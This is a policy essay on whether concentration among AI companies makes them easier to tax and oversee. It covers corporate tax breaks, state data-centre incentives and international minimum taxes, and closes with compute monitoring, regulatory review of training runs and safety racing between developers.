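A company can also collect tax for the government without making a profit. Anthropic lost money in 2025, but employers withhold income tax from their staff's pay even in years when they lose money. In the future that Goldstein and Salib describe, four AI companies with thin margins would owe little tax on their profits, but the government would need only those four to collect a sales tax on the AI services they sold directly to households. Many other businesses would still have to collect the tax on AI that households buy indirectly.

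### Offices for large taxpayers

In almost every country a few companies pay a large share of corporate tax, so tax authorities have reason to give them more attention. At least 62 countries have a special office for their largest taxpayers. *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (Basri, Felix and colleagues, 2021) measured what happened when Indonesia extended this approach in the mid-2000s. It moved the several hundred largest corporate taxpayers in each of 19 regions to new offices, which had four to five times as many staff per company as ordinary offices.

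The government had not kept the files it used to select the companies, so Basri and colleagues compared the selected companies with others in the same region that had reported similar revenue and paid similar tax in 2005. They checked that both groups had followed similar trends before the reform. Over the next six years, the companies in the new offices paid 127 percent more tax, after inflation, than they otherwise would have. Running the offices added costs equal to about 1.5 percent of the extra revenue. Indonesia would have had to increase its top rate on all companies from 30 to 38 percent to raise the same extra corporate income tax.

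These companies didn't grow in order to join the new offices, so the gain came from the staff rather than from size. Size matters because it makes the staff worth hiring. The new offices covered only 4 percent of firms and still raised at least $4 billion. That amount is a poor guide to what the same reform would raise from AI companies. After the move, Indonesian firms reported more revenue and more costs but similar profit margins, which suggests they had been keeping part of their business off the books. A hyperscaler that sells to other large companies and publishes audited accounts has much less opportunity to do that.

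Tax offices elsewhere also watch large firms more closely. Bachas, Fattal Jaef and Jensen (2019), in *Size-Dependent Tax Enforcement and Compliance*, used data on 125,000 firms in 140 countries and found that both enforcement and compliance increased with firm size. Strict enforcement might itself stop firms from growing, which could make a simple comparison of large and small firms misleading. They therefore ranked industries by average firm size in the United States to predict which would have larger firms in developing countries. In the working-paper version, they report that the link between size and enforcement is more common in low-income countries and strongest among the very largest firms.

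When tax authorities concentrate on large taxpayers, a firm that expects more audits as it grows has a reason to stay small. Bachas, Fattal Jaef and Jensen estimate that removing this difference in treatment would raise productivity by 1 to 2 percent. In Spain, according to Basri and colleagues, firms cluster just below the size at which the large-taxpayer office takes over, and those above it report a value-added tax base 20 percent higher than those below. German firms don't cluster, even though audits become much more frequent above each size threshold. *Threshold-dependent tax enforcement and the size distribution of firms* attributes this to the trouble and expense of learning about the thresholds and managing the firm's size around them. An AI developer trying to reach the frontier is unlikely to stay small just to be audited less often.

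### How a tax can fall only on rent

The administrative advantages help a government collect more of the tax due. Large rents may also let it set a higher rate, provided the tax falls only on the rent, as in the earlier example of the $100 million data centre. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) write in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a cash-flow tax can, in theory, fall only on rent. Such a tax lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment at once (full expensing), but not interest.

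Under a cash-flow tax of 40 percent, a company that invests 100 can deduct the full amount, which saves it 40 in tax on its other income, so the investment costs it 60. If it requires a return of 8 percent, it needs 64.8 back a year later. A payoff of 108 leaves 64.8 after tax, so the company breaks even, just as it would with no tax. A payoff of 150 leaves 90, which is 25.2 more than it needs. The government gave up 40 at the start, worth 43.2 a year later at the same 8 percent, and collects 60. Its gain of 16.8 is 40 percent of the 42 in rent (150 minus 108).

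| Payoff | Gain over the required 108 | Company's part | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | −4 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| 108 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 42 | 25.2 | 16.8 |

In effect, the government contributes 40 percent of each investment and takes 40 percent of the payoff. The tax rate doesn't affect which projects are worth doing, because it reduces the company's cost and payoff in the same proportion. For an investment I, a payoff R, a required return r and a tax rate t, the company invests if (1 − t)R is at least (1 − t)(1 + r)I, and the (1 − t) cancels from both sides.

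An ordinary profit tax lacks this property. If the company can deduct the 100 only when the project ends, it makes a taxable profit of 8 on a payoff of 108 and pays 3.2 in tax. That leaves a return of 4.8 percent, so it would not invest.

It also matters whether interest is deductible. Suppose the company borrows the 60 at 8 percent and may deduct the 4.8 of interest as well as the original outlay. The interest deduction saves it another 1.92 in tax, so a project that returns only 4.8 percent becomes worth funding with an 8 percent loan. Korinek and Lockwood point out that existing corporate taxes can subsidise investment in this way when they combine accelerated depreciation with interest deductions.

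### Rents from AI

Korinek and Lockwood think separating rent from normal returns has been of limited use so far, because capital receives only about a third of output. It would be more useful if AI reduced labour's share, particularly if concentration produced large rents. They distinguish between a tax on owning compute, which would discourage investment in it, and a tax on the rents of the companies that produce it. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to supply, including a normal return, and sells for $30,000. The designer would still want to sell it after paying a 40 percent tax on the $20,000 of rent. An annual tax on owning the chip would make data centres more expensive to run, so companies would build fewer of them.

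Korinek and Lockwood list both windfall taxes and antitrust enforcement as ways to deal with monopoly rents. The more antitrust enforcement reduces these rents, the less there is to tax. If an antitrust authority forces the price of the chip down to $10,000, customers keep the $20,000 and there is no rent left to tax. A tax on rent doesn't change the price, because a company that keeps 60 percent of its profit still charges the price that maximizes profit.

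The choice of tax matters most for risky investments, where a large profit may only make up for failures elsewhere. For example, suppose three projects each cost 100, and a year later one will pay 324 and the other two nothing, but nobody knows in advance which will succeed. The average payoff is 108, so investors who require an average return of 8 percent expect no rent. A 40 percent cash-flow tax would collect nothing on balance, because the 120 the government gives up in deductions is worth 129.6 a year later, which is what it collects from the successful project. A 40 percent windfall tax on any payoff above 108 would collect 86.4 from the same project and share none of the losses on the others. This would reduce the average payoff by 28.8, to 79.2, so investors would fund none of the projects.

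Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that high returns may be a reward for risk or innovation. Still, for a distant future in which AI systems own most capital, they suggest windfall taxes that apply once returns pass a set threshold. In the example, the threshold would have to be at least 324 to avoid deterring investment, but a tax starting there would miss many true rents.

The cash-flow tax avoids this only if the government compensates losses as fully as it taxes gains, which Korinek and Lockwood describe as hard to put into practice. A start-up with no other income saves nothing from a deduction of 100 in its first year. If it can carry the loss forward without interest, it pays tax on 8 when the project returns 108 and keeps 104.8, which is less than it needed. Google could make the same investment, use the deduction immediately and break even. So a cash-flow tax without refunds would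 favour established companies and might make the industry more concentrated. A government could pay the start-up 40 in cash, but voters may not like giving money to AI companies that make losses.

### Avoidance

Employees can expose a false payroll, but they are little help against a legal arrangement that the company has already disclosed in its tax return. *Effective Tax Rates, Firm Size and the Global Minimum Tax* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which evasion tends to fall as firms get larger, while avoidance increases. Multinationals move profit by setting the prices their subsidiaries charge one another, lending between subsidiaries, and placing patents and other intangible assets in low-tax countries.

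Intangible assets are especially important in AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes the industry's tax base as intangible, mobile and spread across many services. A company can't easily move a data centre, but it may be able to assign the rights to a model to a foreign subsidiary. Suppose the company makes a profit of 100 in a country that taxes profit at 25 percent, then pays a royalty of 80 to a subsidiary taxed at 5 percent. Its total tax falls from 25 to 9. Tax authorities can object that unrelated companies would have agreed a lower royalty, but this may be hard to prove when no other company has sold the rights to a similar model.

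Tax planning also has a fixed cost, so it is better value for large firms. If the arrangement above costs $5 million a year in lawyers and accountants, it pays for itself only when annual profits exceed about $31 million. A company with $50 billion in profits would save $8 billion in tax.

### Do large firms pay higher or lower rates?

The combined effect of closer enforcement and better avoidance should appear in a company's effective tax rate, the share of its profit that it pays in tax. Two theories make opposite predictions about this rate for large firms. The political-power theory, which researchers often trace to Salamon and Siegfried's *Economic Power and Political Influence* (1977), holds that large firms use their resources to win favourable tax rules and so pay lower rates. The political-cost theory, which the accounting scholar Jerold Zimmerman tested in 1983, holds that they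 pay higher rates because they attract public attention and make good targets for politicians.

Decades of research have not settled whether large firms pay higher or lower tax rates. *Taxes and firm size* (Belz, von Hagen and Steffens, 2019) collected 56 studies and found no clear tendency towards either theory. The results depend partly on how size is measured. *Do Large Companies Have Lower Effective Corporate Tax Rates?* examined firms in 21 European countries between 1992 and 2004. Companies with more employees paid lower rates, while companies with more assets paid higher ones, though the link with assets was weaker. AI companies tend to have a lot of equipment per employee, so even if both results hold, it is unclear which applies to them.

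Most older research uses published accounts, which follow different rules from tax returns. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues used firms' tax returns from 16 countries, including Mexico, South Africa and Greece. Effective tax rates rose with firm size until about the ninth decile and then usually fell. The largest 1 percent of firms paid a rate 2.2 percentage points lower than other firms in the top tenth, mainly because they used more tax credits and exemptions. More than a quarter of the largest firms paid under 15 percent, although 13 of the 16 countries had statutory rates of at least 25 percent.

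These figures probably understate the largest firms' advantage. Paying a royalty to a foreign subsidiary reduces both the profit on a firm's tax return and its tax, so its effective rate barely changes. But Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the governments may have intended the pattern. None of the 16 countries is home to a hyperscaler.

Hager and Baines (2020) found that large US nonfinancial corporations had a tax advantage both at home and abroad. In *Does the US Tax Code Encourage Market Concentration?* (2023), they ranked listed companies by revenue and compared the top tenth's share of all profit before and after tax. For most of the 1970s, tax reduced that share. Between 2019 and 2022, it raised the share by 2.32 percentage points, and by 3.79 points for profits earned in the United States. The larger domestic effect is surprising because people usually associate big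 companies' tax advantages with foreign havens.

This measure can exaggerate the advantage, because many smaller companies lose money. Suppose large firms earn 100, some small firms earn 20 and other small firms lose 10. The large firms have 91 percent of the total profit of 110. If every profitable firm pays the same 25 percent rate, the large firms keep 75, the profitable small firms keep 15 and the others still lose 10, so the large firms' share rises to 94 percent. Hager and Baines note that losses can push the top tenth's share above 100 percent, as they did from 1999 to 2002. The 2.32 points could therefore come largely from losses, and the tax returns from 16 countries are better evidence that the very largest firms pay lower rates.

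### Size and market concentration

Nearly all of this research concerns firm size and has little to do with market share. Salamon and Siegfried treated firm size and market concentration as separate sources of political influence in 1977, but later writers often treat them as the same thing. An industry of twenty large companies would have most of the administrative advantages of an industry of five. In the whistleblower example, evasion stops being profitable once a firm has 110 employees, and merging two companies with 5,000 employees each adds almost nothing to the chance of exposure.

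Having fewer companies saves audit staff, but the Indonesian figures suggest the saving is small. If intensive supervision costs 1.5 percent of the extra revenue it brings in, supervising three times as many companies for the same revenue would cost 4.5 percent. The cost could be much higher for multinationals with complicated accounts, and a tax authority may be unable to find enough specialists at any price. Even so, a government could probably improve enforcement more by hiring auditors than by having fewer companies to audit.

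Concentration can also make auditing harder. To check what one division of a company charges another, a tax authority looks for similar sales between unrelated companies, and a market with only a few integrated firms has fewer such sales. For example, when Google kept all its TPUs for itself, they had no market price. Now that other companies buy and rent them, an auditor can compare Google's internal charges with what those companies pay.

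*Large and Influential* (Riedel and Simmler, 2021), a study of how German municipalities set their local business tax, comes closer to testing concentration. An earlier version of the paper describes lower taxes where economic activity is more concentrated in a few firms, and suggests that large firms lobby more and bargain better. But this is concentration within a town, and a factory that employs half the residents may have a tiny share of the market it sells to. The result is therefore about a town's dependence on an employer or taxpayer. A country could depend on its AI companies in the same way even if they competed fiercely with one another.

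Rent is the one advantage that depends directly on market power, and it comes at customers' expense. If the government taxes rent at 40 percent, it collects 40 cents of each dollar that customers pay above the competitive price, and the company keeps 60. If competition removed the overcharge, customers would keep the whole dollar, and the government could still tax what they did with it.

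## How much tax do the leading AI firms pay?

In 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet paid between 1.4 and 7.9 percent of their American profits in federal income tax, although the official rate is 21 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic were unprofitable and owed no federal corporate income tax. The low rates are partly temporary, because about two-thirds of the tax breaks the four companies itemised only postpone tax. Most of these breaks are also general rules that Congress did not write for AI, so the low payments are weaker evidence of capture than they may appear.

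### The figures for 2025

The best-known figures come from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a liberal research group in Washington. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase together received more than 40 percent of all the federal income tax breaks ITEP had found for 2025. The five technology companies received $75 billion of the $83 billion.

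ITEP takes 21 percent of the U.S. profit a company reports to shareholders, subtracts the federal income tax the company paid, and counts the difference as tax avoided. Amazon made $89.0 billion in U.S. profit, so it would have paid $18.7 billion at the full rate. It paid about $1.2 billion, and ITEP counts the other $17.5 billion as tax avoided. "Tax avoided" covers legal deductions that Congress intended as well as aggressive tax planning.

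Other large companies also paid less than 21 percent. By October 2026 ITEP had examined 706 profitable corporations and calculated an average rate of 10.4 percent, which its *Corporate Taxes* describes as the lowest in over 40 years of its research. Without Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, the average is about 12 percent. Those four together paid 4.3 percent, little more than a third of that rate.

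### The dispute over what counts as a tax break

Michel (2026) objects in *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?* that ITEP compares profit calculated under accounting rules with tax calculated under tax law. Michel writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and would abolish the corporate income tax. He imagines a company that earns $10 million and spends it all on a machine. Its accounts spread the cost over ten years, so they show a profit of $9 million. Tax law lets it deduct the whole cost at once, so its taxable income is zero. ITEP would report that the company made $9 million in profit and paid no tax.

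Michel's conclusion that the company made no real profit that year goes too far, because the company still owns a machine worth most of $10 million. But it has no deductions left for that machine, so it will pay more tax in later years than its accounts suggest, which a single year's tax figure doesn't show.

He makes a similar objection about stock options. Suppose an employee receives an option that the company values at $10 in its accounts, and later gains $50 from it. The company deducts $50, and ITEP counts the tax saved on the extra $40, which is $8.40, as a tax break. But the employee has to report the $50 as income and would pay $18.50 on it at the top federal rate of 37 percent, which is more than the company saves. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) raise a different concern in their ITEP report, *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, which is that a few highly profitable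 technology companies get most of the benefit.

ITEP's *Corporate Tax Avoidance* lists the main tax breaks each company disclosed, which can be used to estimate how much of the dispute is about timing. This table counts depreciation and research expensing as breaks that postpone tax. The last column covers research credits, stock options and a deduction for income that American companies earn abroad from patents and similar assets. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

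| Company | US profit | Rate paid (%) | Tax below 21% | Breaks that postpone tax | Other listed breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 144.4 | 7.9 | 19.0 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| Microsoft | 100.9 | 2.4 | 18.7 | 13.6 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 1.4 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Meta | 79.4 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| All four | 413.7 | 4.3 | 69.1 | 44.9 | 23.3 |

The last two columns don't add up to the tax avoided, because companies disclose these items inconsistently and some other rules increase their tax. Still, about 66 percent of the listed breaks postpone tax. Michel's objection is therefore strong for Microsoft and Meta but much weaker for Alphabet, which gained mostly from breaks it never has to pay back.

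### What a delay is worth

Suppose a company spends $100 million on processors. If it can deduct the whole amount at once, it saves $21 million in tax that year. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it saves $4.2 million a year, starting immediately. Full expensing therefore defers $16.8 million of tax. The company saves $21 million in total either way, so it gains only from having the money sooner. At 8 percent interest, the five annual savings are worth

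4.2 × (1 + 1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + 1/1.08³ + 1/1.08⁴) = 18.1

million dollars today. The lasting gain is the difference between 21 and 18.1, or about $2.9 million. ITEP's method would count a tax break of $16.8 million in the first year, then show the company paying $4.2 million more than the full rate in each of the next four.

A company that keeps investing can put off those higher payments. If it buys $100 million of processors every year, its deferred tax reaches $42 million in the fourth year and stays at that level until it stops buying. If its purchases double each year, its new deductions always exceed the ones it has used up, and its tax bill stays low. Wamhoff and Gardner compare the deferral to an interest-free loan from the tax authority. The hyperscalers' capital spending is still growing quickly, so their low tax rates will probably last until that growth slows. If the rates stay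 low after that, Michel's defence will look much weaker.

Korinek and Lockwood point out that borrowing can turn the delay into a subsidy if the company deducts both the equipment and the interest on the loan that paid for it. At the American tax rate of 21 percent, the company can then break even on an 8 percent loan with processors that return only 6.3 percent, and taxpayers cover the difference. American law limits interest deductions, as EconoFact notes. The hyperscalers have also paid for most of their data centres from their own cash, so the subsidy will matter more if they have to borrow.

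### The 2025 tax law

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, made full expensing of equipment permanent and restored the immediate deduction of research costs. His 2017 tax law had required companies to spread research costs over five years, which made that law look less expensive, although Wamhoff and Gardner doubt that lawmakers ever meant the requirement to last. The 2025 law also let companies catch up on deductions for research they had already done, so those deductions can't have encouraged that research.

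Meta's federal income tax fell from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, while its profit hardly changed, according to *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Almazora, 2026). The 2024 bill was already only about 12 percent of profit, so rules already in force that year account for around half of the gap between Meta's 2025 rate and the statutory 21 percent. Amazon's bill fell from $9 billion to $1.2 billion. In July 2026, Microsoft reported a current tax bill of $2.5 billion, down from $14.1 billion the year before.

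*Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler 2026) reports that tax payments from all corporations were down 25 percent, or $96 billion, after a 15 percent fall the previous year. The causes include AI spending, tariff refunds, and the end of a temporary charge on overseas profits, which many companies finished paying in 2025. Nobody can yet say precisely how much each contributed, because companies don't explain their quarterly payments.

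Goldman Sachs expects AI spending in the United States to approach $600 billion in 2026. If all of it went on equipment that companies would otherwise deduct evenly over five years, full expensing would defer about $100 billion of tax on that year's purchases. The lasting cost to the government would be about $17 billion. Both figures are rough upper limits, because some of the money pays for buildings and the previous law already allowed faster deductions than an even five-year schedule.

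A minimum tax from 2022 was supposed to stop large companies from reducing their tax bills this far. It applies to corporations whose profits average more than $1 billion a year, and charges 15 percent of the profit they report to shareholders. But Congress let companies subtract accelerated depreciation first. Suppose a company reports a profit of 100, subtracts 60 in accelerated depreciation, and owes 4 in ordinary tax. The subtraction lowers its minimum tax from 15 to 6 (15 percent of 40), so it pays another 2 on top of its ordinary tax instead of another 11.

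Congress made no such exception for research costs, and Meta expected the minimum tax to cancel $16 billion of its savings from the 2025 law. In February 2026, the Treasury issued guidance that let companies subtract the catch-up research deductions as well. Wamhoff and Gardner argue that this contradicts the statute. Faler reports that Meta told investors the change alone saved it billions of dollars.

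### Developers without profits

Corporate income tax falls on profit, so a developer that spends more than it earns owes none, however large its revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI in this position. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show it was close to breaking even. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion. Its operating loss over the first nine months was about $1.3 billion. The accounts also show a net loss of over $80 billion for the first half of the year, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that this came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the business is profitable, and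 Mowshowitz thinks it is.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 didn't create a corporate tax bill, since money from selling new shares is not taxable income, but it did produce tax from the company's employees. Sisney (2026), in *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*, cites an estimate by California's Legislative Analyst's Office that the listing added about $1 billion to the personal income tax that employers withheld for the state that month. Anthropic was collecting tax for the state, as Kleven and colleagues would expect of a large employer. Dobler (2026), in *Anthropic-IPO*, warns that such income makes California's budget more vulnerable, and the state can't expect a listing of this size every year.

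Past losses will reduce Anthropic's tax once it becomes profitable. American companies can carry losses forward indefinitely but can use them to cancel only 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. A developer with $20 billion of old losses and $10 billion of new taxable profit could cancel $8 billion and pay 21 percent of the remaining $2 billion. Its bill would be $420 million, or 4.2 percent of that year's profit. Paying employees in shares may delay tax further, because a company can usually deduct the amount that employees report as income from those shares.

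### How states compete for data centres

State sales tax exemptions can be worth more to a company than federal expensing, because they cancel tax instead of delaying it. In a state with a 6 percent sales tax, an exemption on $100 million of servers saves $6 million, about twice the lasting gain from expensing the same servers. TIME (2025) counted more than 30 states with incentives for data centres. Illinois exempts servers, software, cooling systems and building materials from sales tax for up to 20 years, and gives a credit worth 20 percent of construction workers' wages. The number of exempt projects there rose from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024, according to a report that Fortune (2026) quotes.

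These exemptions have become much more expensive. Bloomberg's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025) cites a figure from the research group Good Jobs First of $3.1 billion a year for ten states. By May 2026, Georgia alone estimated its annual cost at $2.6 billion, and Texas had raised its estimate from $150 million to over $1 billion. Fortune (2026) also reports that Meta will receive $3.3 billion in tax breaks for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which was to cost $10 billion. The total may be higher than reported. Illinois stopped publishing its annual loss in the 2023 financial year, and most states don't require basic disclosure, according to the Bloomberg commentary *AI Boom Should Prompt States to Rein in Data Center Tax Losses*.

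Lawmakers say that data centres would go elsewhere without the exemptions. They may be right about their own states even if the country as a whole gains nothing from the exemptions. Suppose a company is going to build a data centre in one of two equally suitable states, and it would bring either state $50 million in tax and other benefits. If one state offers a $10 million exemption, the other can offer $11 million and still come out ahead, and the bidding can continue until the winner has given away nearly all of the $50 million.

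The company gets its exemption here without corrupting or even persuading anyone. Concentration probably strengthens its position, because there are few projects as large as Hyperion. If a hundred developers were each building a small data centre, a state that lost one bid would have many other chances. Gray (2025), in *States Are Opening a Pandora's Box of Data Centers*, notes that Richland Parish, where Meta is building Hyperion, has just over 20,000 residents and expected 5,000 construction workers from other states. States could avoid this problem by agreeing not to bid against each other, or Congress could limit the exemptions, even if the industry stayed as concentrated as it is.

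### Do low payments show capture?

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, a critic must show that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry caused the move. Full expensing is a poor example of this. Michel points out that every major tax bill since the early 2000s, under presidents of both parties, has included some form of accelerated depreciation, and that many economists support it. Faler describes the 2025 provisions as breaks for business investment of all kinds.

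The lobbying of Congress to restore research deductions was broad, too. According to Wamhoff and Gardner, the companies involved included a brewery, a sausage business and a developer of casino games. The theory that a few large firms dominate politics predicts a much narrower group.

Even though the rule is general, legislators could have known who would benefit most. Before Congress passed the law, Gardner and Marasini calculated that restoring the research deduction would reduce the combined tax rate of five large companies, including Tesla, from 20 to 7 percent over three years. Wamhoff and Gardner also argue that technology leaders supported Trump to obtain favourable policies, and mention that Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk attended his 2025 inauguration. Their attendance shows that they had access, but not that any of them changed the tax law. In September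 2026, three Democratic senators asked Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet to describe their lobbying before the law passed. Full answers would be better evidence of whether the companies influenced it.

The change to the minimum tax looks more like capture. Only very large corporations pay that tax, the Treasury loosened it without a vote in Congress, and Meta had said publicly how much it stood to lose. However, the Trump administration wanted lower corporate taxes anyway and might have issued the same guidance without any pressure from Meta.

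The deductions' value to the public also depends on whether they increase investment. Matthew Gardner of ITEP told Faler that the idea of companies building data centres because of tax law "doesn't pass the laugh test". The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, warned that limiting the deductions would discourage some investment without raising much revenue in the long run. Both could be largely right. A lasting gain of $2.9 million on a $100 million purchase amounts to a 2.9 percent discount, while the price of renting a processor rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Few AI projects can depend on a discount that small, but ending it would also raise far less than the $83 billion in ITEP's headline.

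Weaker enforcement may matter more in future. Leddy's *Experts Find Profitable Corporations Paid Little or No Federal Income Tax* reports that in April 2026 senators from both parties questioned the head of the tax authority about uncollected tax, and that some doubted it could still audit large corporations after the previous year's staff cuts. Holland described such cuts as one way for a government to avoid enforcing the law. But the cuts can't explain ITEP's figures, which come from tax breaks that the companies disclosed.

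### Countries with the customers but not the companies

Most governments have to tax AI companies that are based, and often report their profits, in another country. Microsoft reports a large share of its worldwide profit in Ireland but has few of its employees there, according to ITEP. A country where Microsoft has many customers may therefore have little of that profit to tax.

Some countries responded with digital services taxes, which fall on revenue from local users. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of services in a country but pays most of its income to a foreign subsidiary as royalties, leaving a local profit of $10 million. A 25 percent profit tax raises $2.5 million, while a 3 percent tax on revenue raises $30 million. A revenue tax is easy to calculate and hard to avoid, but it falls even on companies that make no profit. Most of these countries designed the tax for online advertising,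 marketplaces and social media, so it may not cover subscriptions to AI models.

Canada had the ability to tax these companies but gave way under American pressure. Its 3 percent digital tax covered revenue back to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada announced on 29 June that it would withdraw it, and talks resumed. Britain kept its 2 percent tax when it reached a trade agreement with the United States in May 2025. That August, Trump threatened countries that kept digital taxes with new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. The Supreme Court has since struck down some of his tariffs, making that form of retaliation harder, but the United States can still impose tariffs under other laws. A country that wants to build data centres may also fear losing access to chips more than it fears tariffs.

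The global minimum tax was meant to solve part of the same problem. Under a 2021 deal among more than 130 countries, large multinationals would pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits wherever they booked them. If a company paid less in one country, its home government could collect the difference. If the home government declined, a backstop rule let other countries where the company operated collect it, in proportion to the company's employees and physical assets there. A country with many data centres would have received a larger share. Brookings (2026) describes the tax as poised to reach nearly all multinational income by 2026, including that of companies from countries that had not adopted it.

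The Trump administration rejected the agreement in 2025. A draft of that year's tax law would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries that used the backstop or digital services taxes. Congress dropped the provision after the other G7 countries agreed in June to exempt American multinationals from both the home-government rule and the backstop. In January 2026, the wider group of countries negotiating through the OECD accepted the exemption. A country can still charge 15 percent on profits that American companies book there, which helps Ireland but does little for countries where those companies have customers but book little profit.

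*Trump Clears Way for Corporate Tax Dodge Hidden in the Fine Print* (Drucker and Freedman, 2026), a *New York Times* review of nearly 500 companies' filings, concludes that the American withdrawal let companies avoid at least $40 billion in income taxes since the start of 2025 by attributing profits to places such as Bermuda and Cyprus. That total covers every industry, and some of the profits might have gone to those places anyway.

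Amazon paid 1.4 percent at home, but its rate would have been higher as calculated under the minimum tax rules, which generally count tax deferred through fast deductions on equipment as already paid. The minimum tax would therefore have added less to Amazon's bill than the 1.4 percent rate suggests.

The companies' influence in Washington may help explain these threats, but the United States also has its own reasons to make them. Tax that Canada or France collects from an American company can reduce what the company owes at home, and nearly all of the largest AI companies outside China are American. A foreign government that taxes the industry is therefore usually in dispute with the United States as well as the companies.

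## Are a few large AI developers easier to oversee?

A government can find, question and stop a few large developers more easily than hundreds of small ones. In June 2026, a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide. But officials rely on the companies for most of their information about the models, and they have little control over an open-weight model once its developer has published it.

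### Monitoring compute

The best-known version of this argument is about hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can monitor compute more easily than data, algorithms or skilled staff. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a developer can't easily hide it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a particular buyer, while anyone can copy an algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. Each type of sensitive equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

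Ease of oversight depends largely on the size of data centres rather than on how few companies own them. A site that draws a gigawatt of electricity is hard to miss, so fifty developers with one such site each would all be visible. Concentration matters more for cutting off supply, because a government that wants to keep chips from a buyer needs to instruct only a few sellers.

Monitoring compute also reveals only part of what a regulator needs to know. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same research, that a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses, when it uses them and how much internet traffic passes through them. Constant traffic suggests that the customer is answering users' queries, while light traffic suggests training. The provider could therefore tell a regulator that someone was probably training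 a large model, but the regulator would have to test the model to find out whether it was dangerous.

The American government briefly required developers to report this kind of information. Sastry and colleagues note that officials used to learn about most advanced models only when the developers announced them. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government could still have monitored large training runs, which were as easy to detect as before, but it was no longer willing to.

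### Reviewing developers one at a time

Belfield argues that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, and expected each to carry out a frontier training run only once or twice a year, for a total of at most 20 runs. If a team of 15 specialists needs three months to review a run, five teams, or 75 people, could review all 20. At the same rate, 500 developers could carry out 1,000 runs a year, and the government would need 3,750 specialists to review them. Developers now release models more often than Belfield assumed, so there is more to review, but the workload still grows with the number of developers.

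Reviews could then be demanding. Belfield suggests that developers might have to make a structured case that a training run is safe before they start it, as operators of nuclear power stations do. Inspectors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. With several developers rather than one, a regulator could compare the developers' answers, as utility regulators compare companies' costs.

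### Racing and accidents

Developers with fewer rivals might also take more care, because they have less reason to hurry. Suppose a company is considering another month of safety tests, and each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing an equally good model in that time. The chance that at least one rival releases one first is 19 percent with two rivals and 61 percent with nine.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's decision determines the chance of disaster. Extra teams can make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does. Hostility between the teams can also increase the danger, so two bitter rivals might be worse than five friendly ones. Surprisingly, better information about the teams' capabilities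 can increase the danger too, so a regulator that published every developer's progress might make the race more dangerous.

A company with a large market share also bears more of the damage that an accident does to its industry. Suppose an accident would cost AI companies $100 billion in lost sales and new restrictions, split by market share. A precaution that costs $1 billion and makes the accident 3 percentage points less likely is worth $3 billion to the industry. A company with half the market would gain $1.5 billion from the precaution and a company with a fifth would gain $600 million, so only the larger company would pay for it.

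But if the accident would also cost the public $1 trillion, even a monopolist has no financial reason to consider that loss unless the law makes it pay. Concentration therefore gives developers much more reason to prevent harm to their own industry than to prevent harm to everyone else.

Vipra and Korinek also describe ways concentration could reduce safety. Companies with monopoly profits can afford to build more powerful models sooner, and customers with few alternatives find it harder to punish poor quality by leaving. Developers could instead slow a race by agreeing on safety measures while remaining separate companies. They suggest that competition authorities explain which agreements they would allow, since similar agreements on environmental standards have sometimes raised problems under competition law. Vipra and Korinek also warn that companies that evaluate one another's models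 might agree to be lenient.

### Merging rivals and merging layers

The effect of a merger on safety may depend on whether the merging companies are rivals or supplier and customer. In a hypothetical industry with only five companies, one makes chips, another runs data centres, a third collects data, a fourth trains models and a fifth adapts them for customers. None has a rival to race against, and each depends on the other four. If the company that trains models wants to do something dangerous, any of the others can slow it down by refusing to cooperate.

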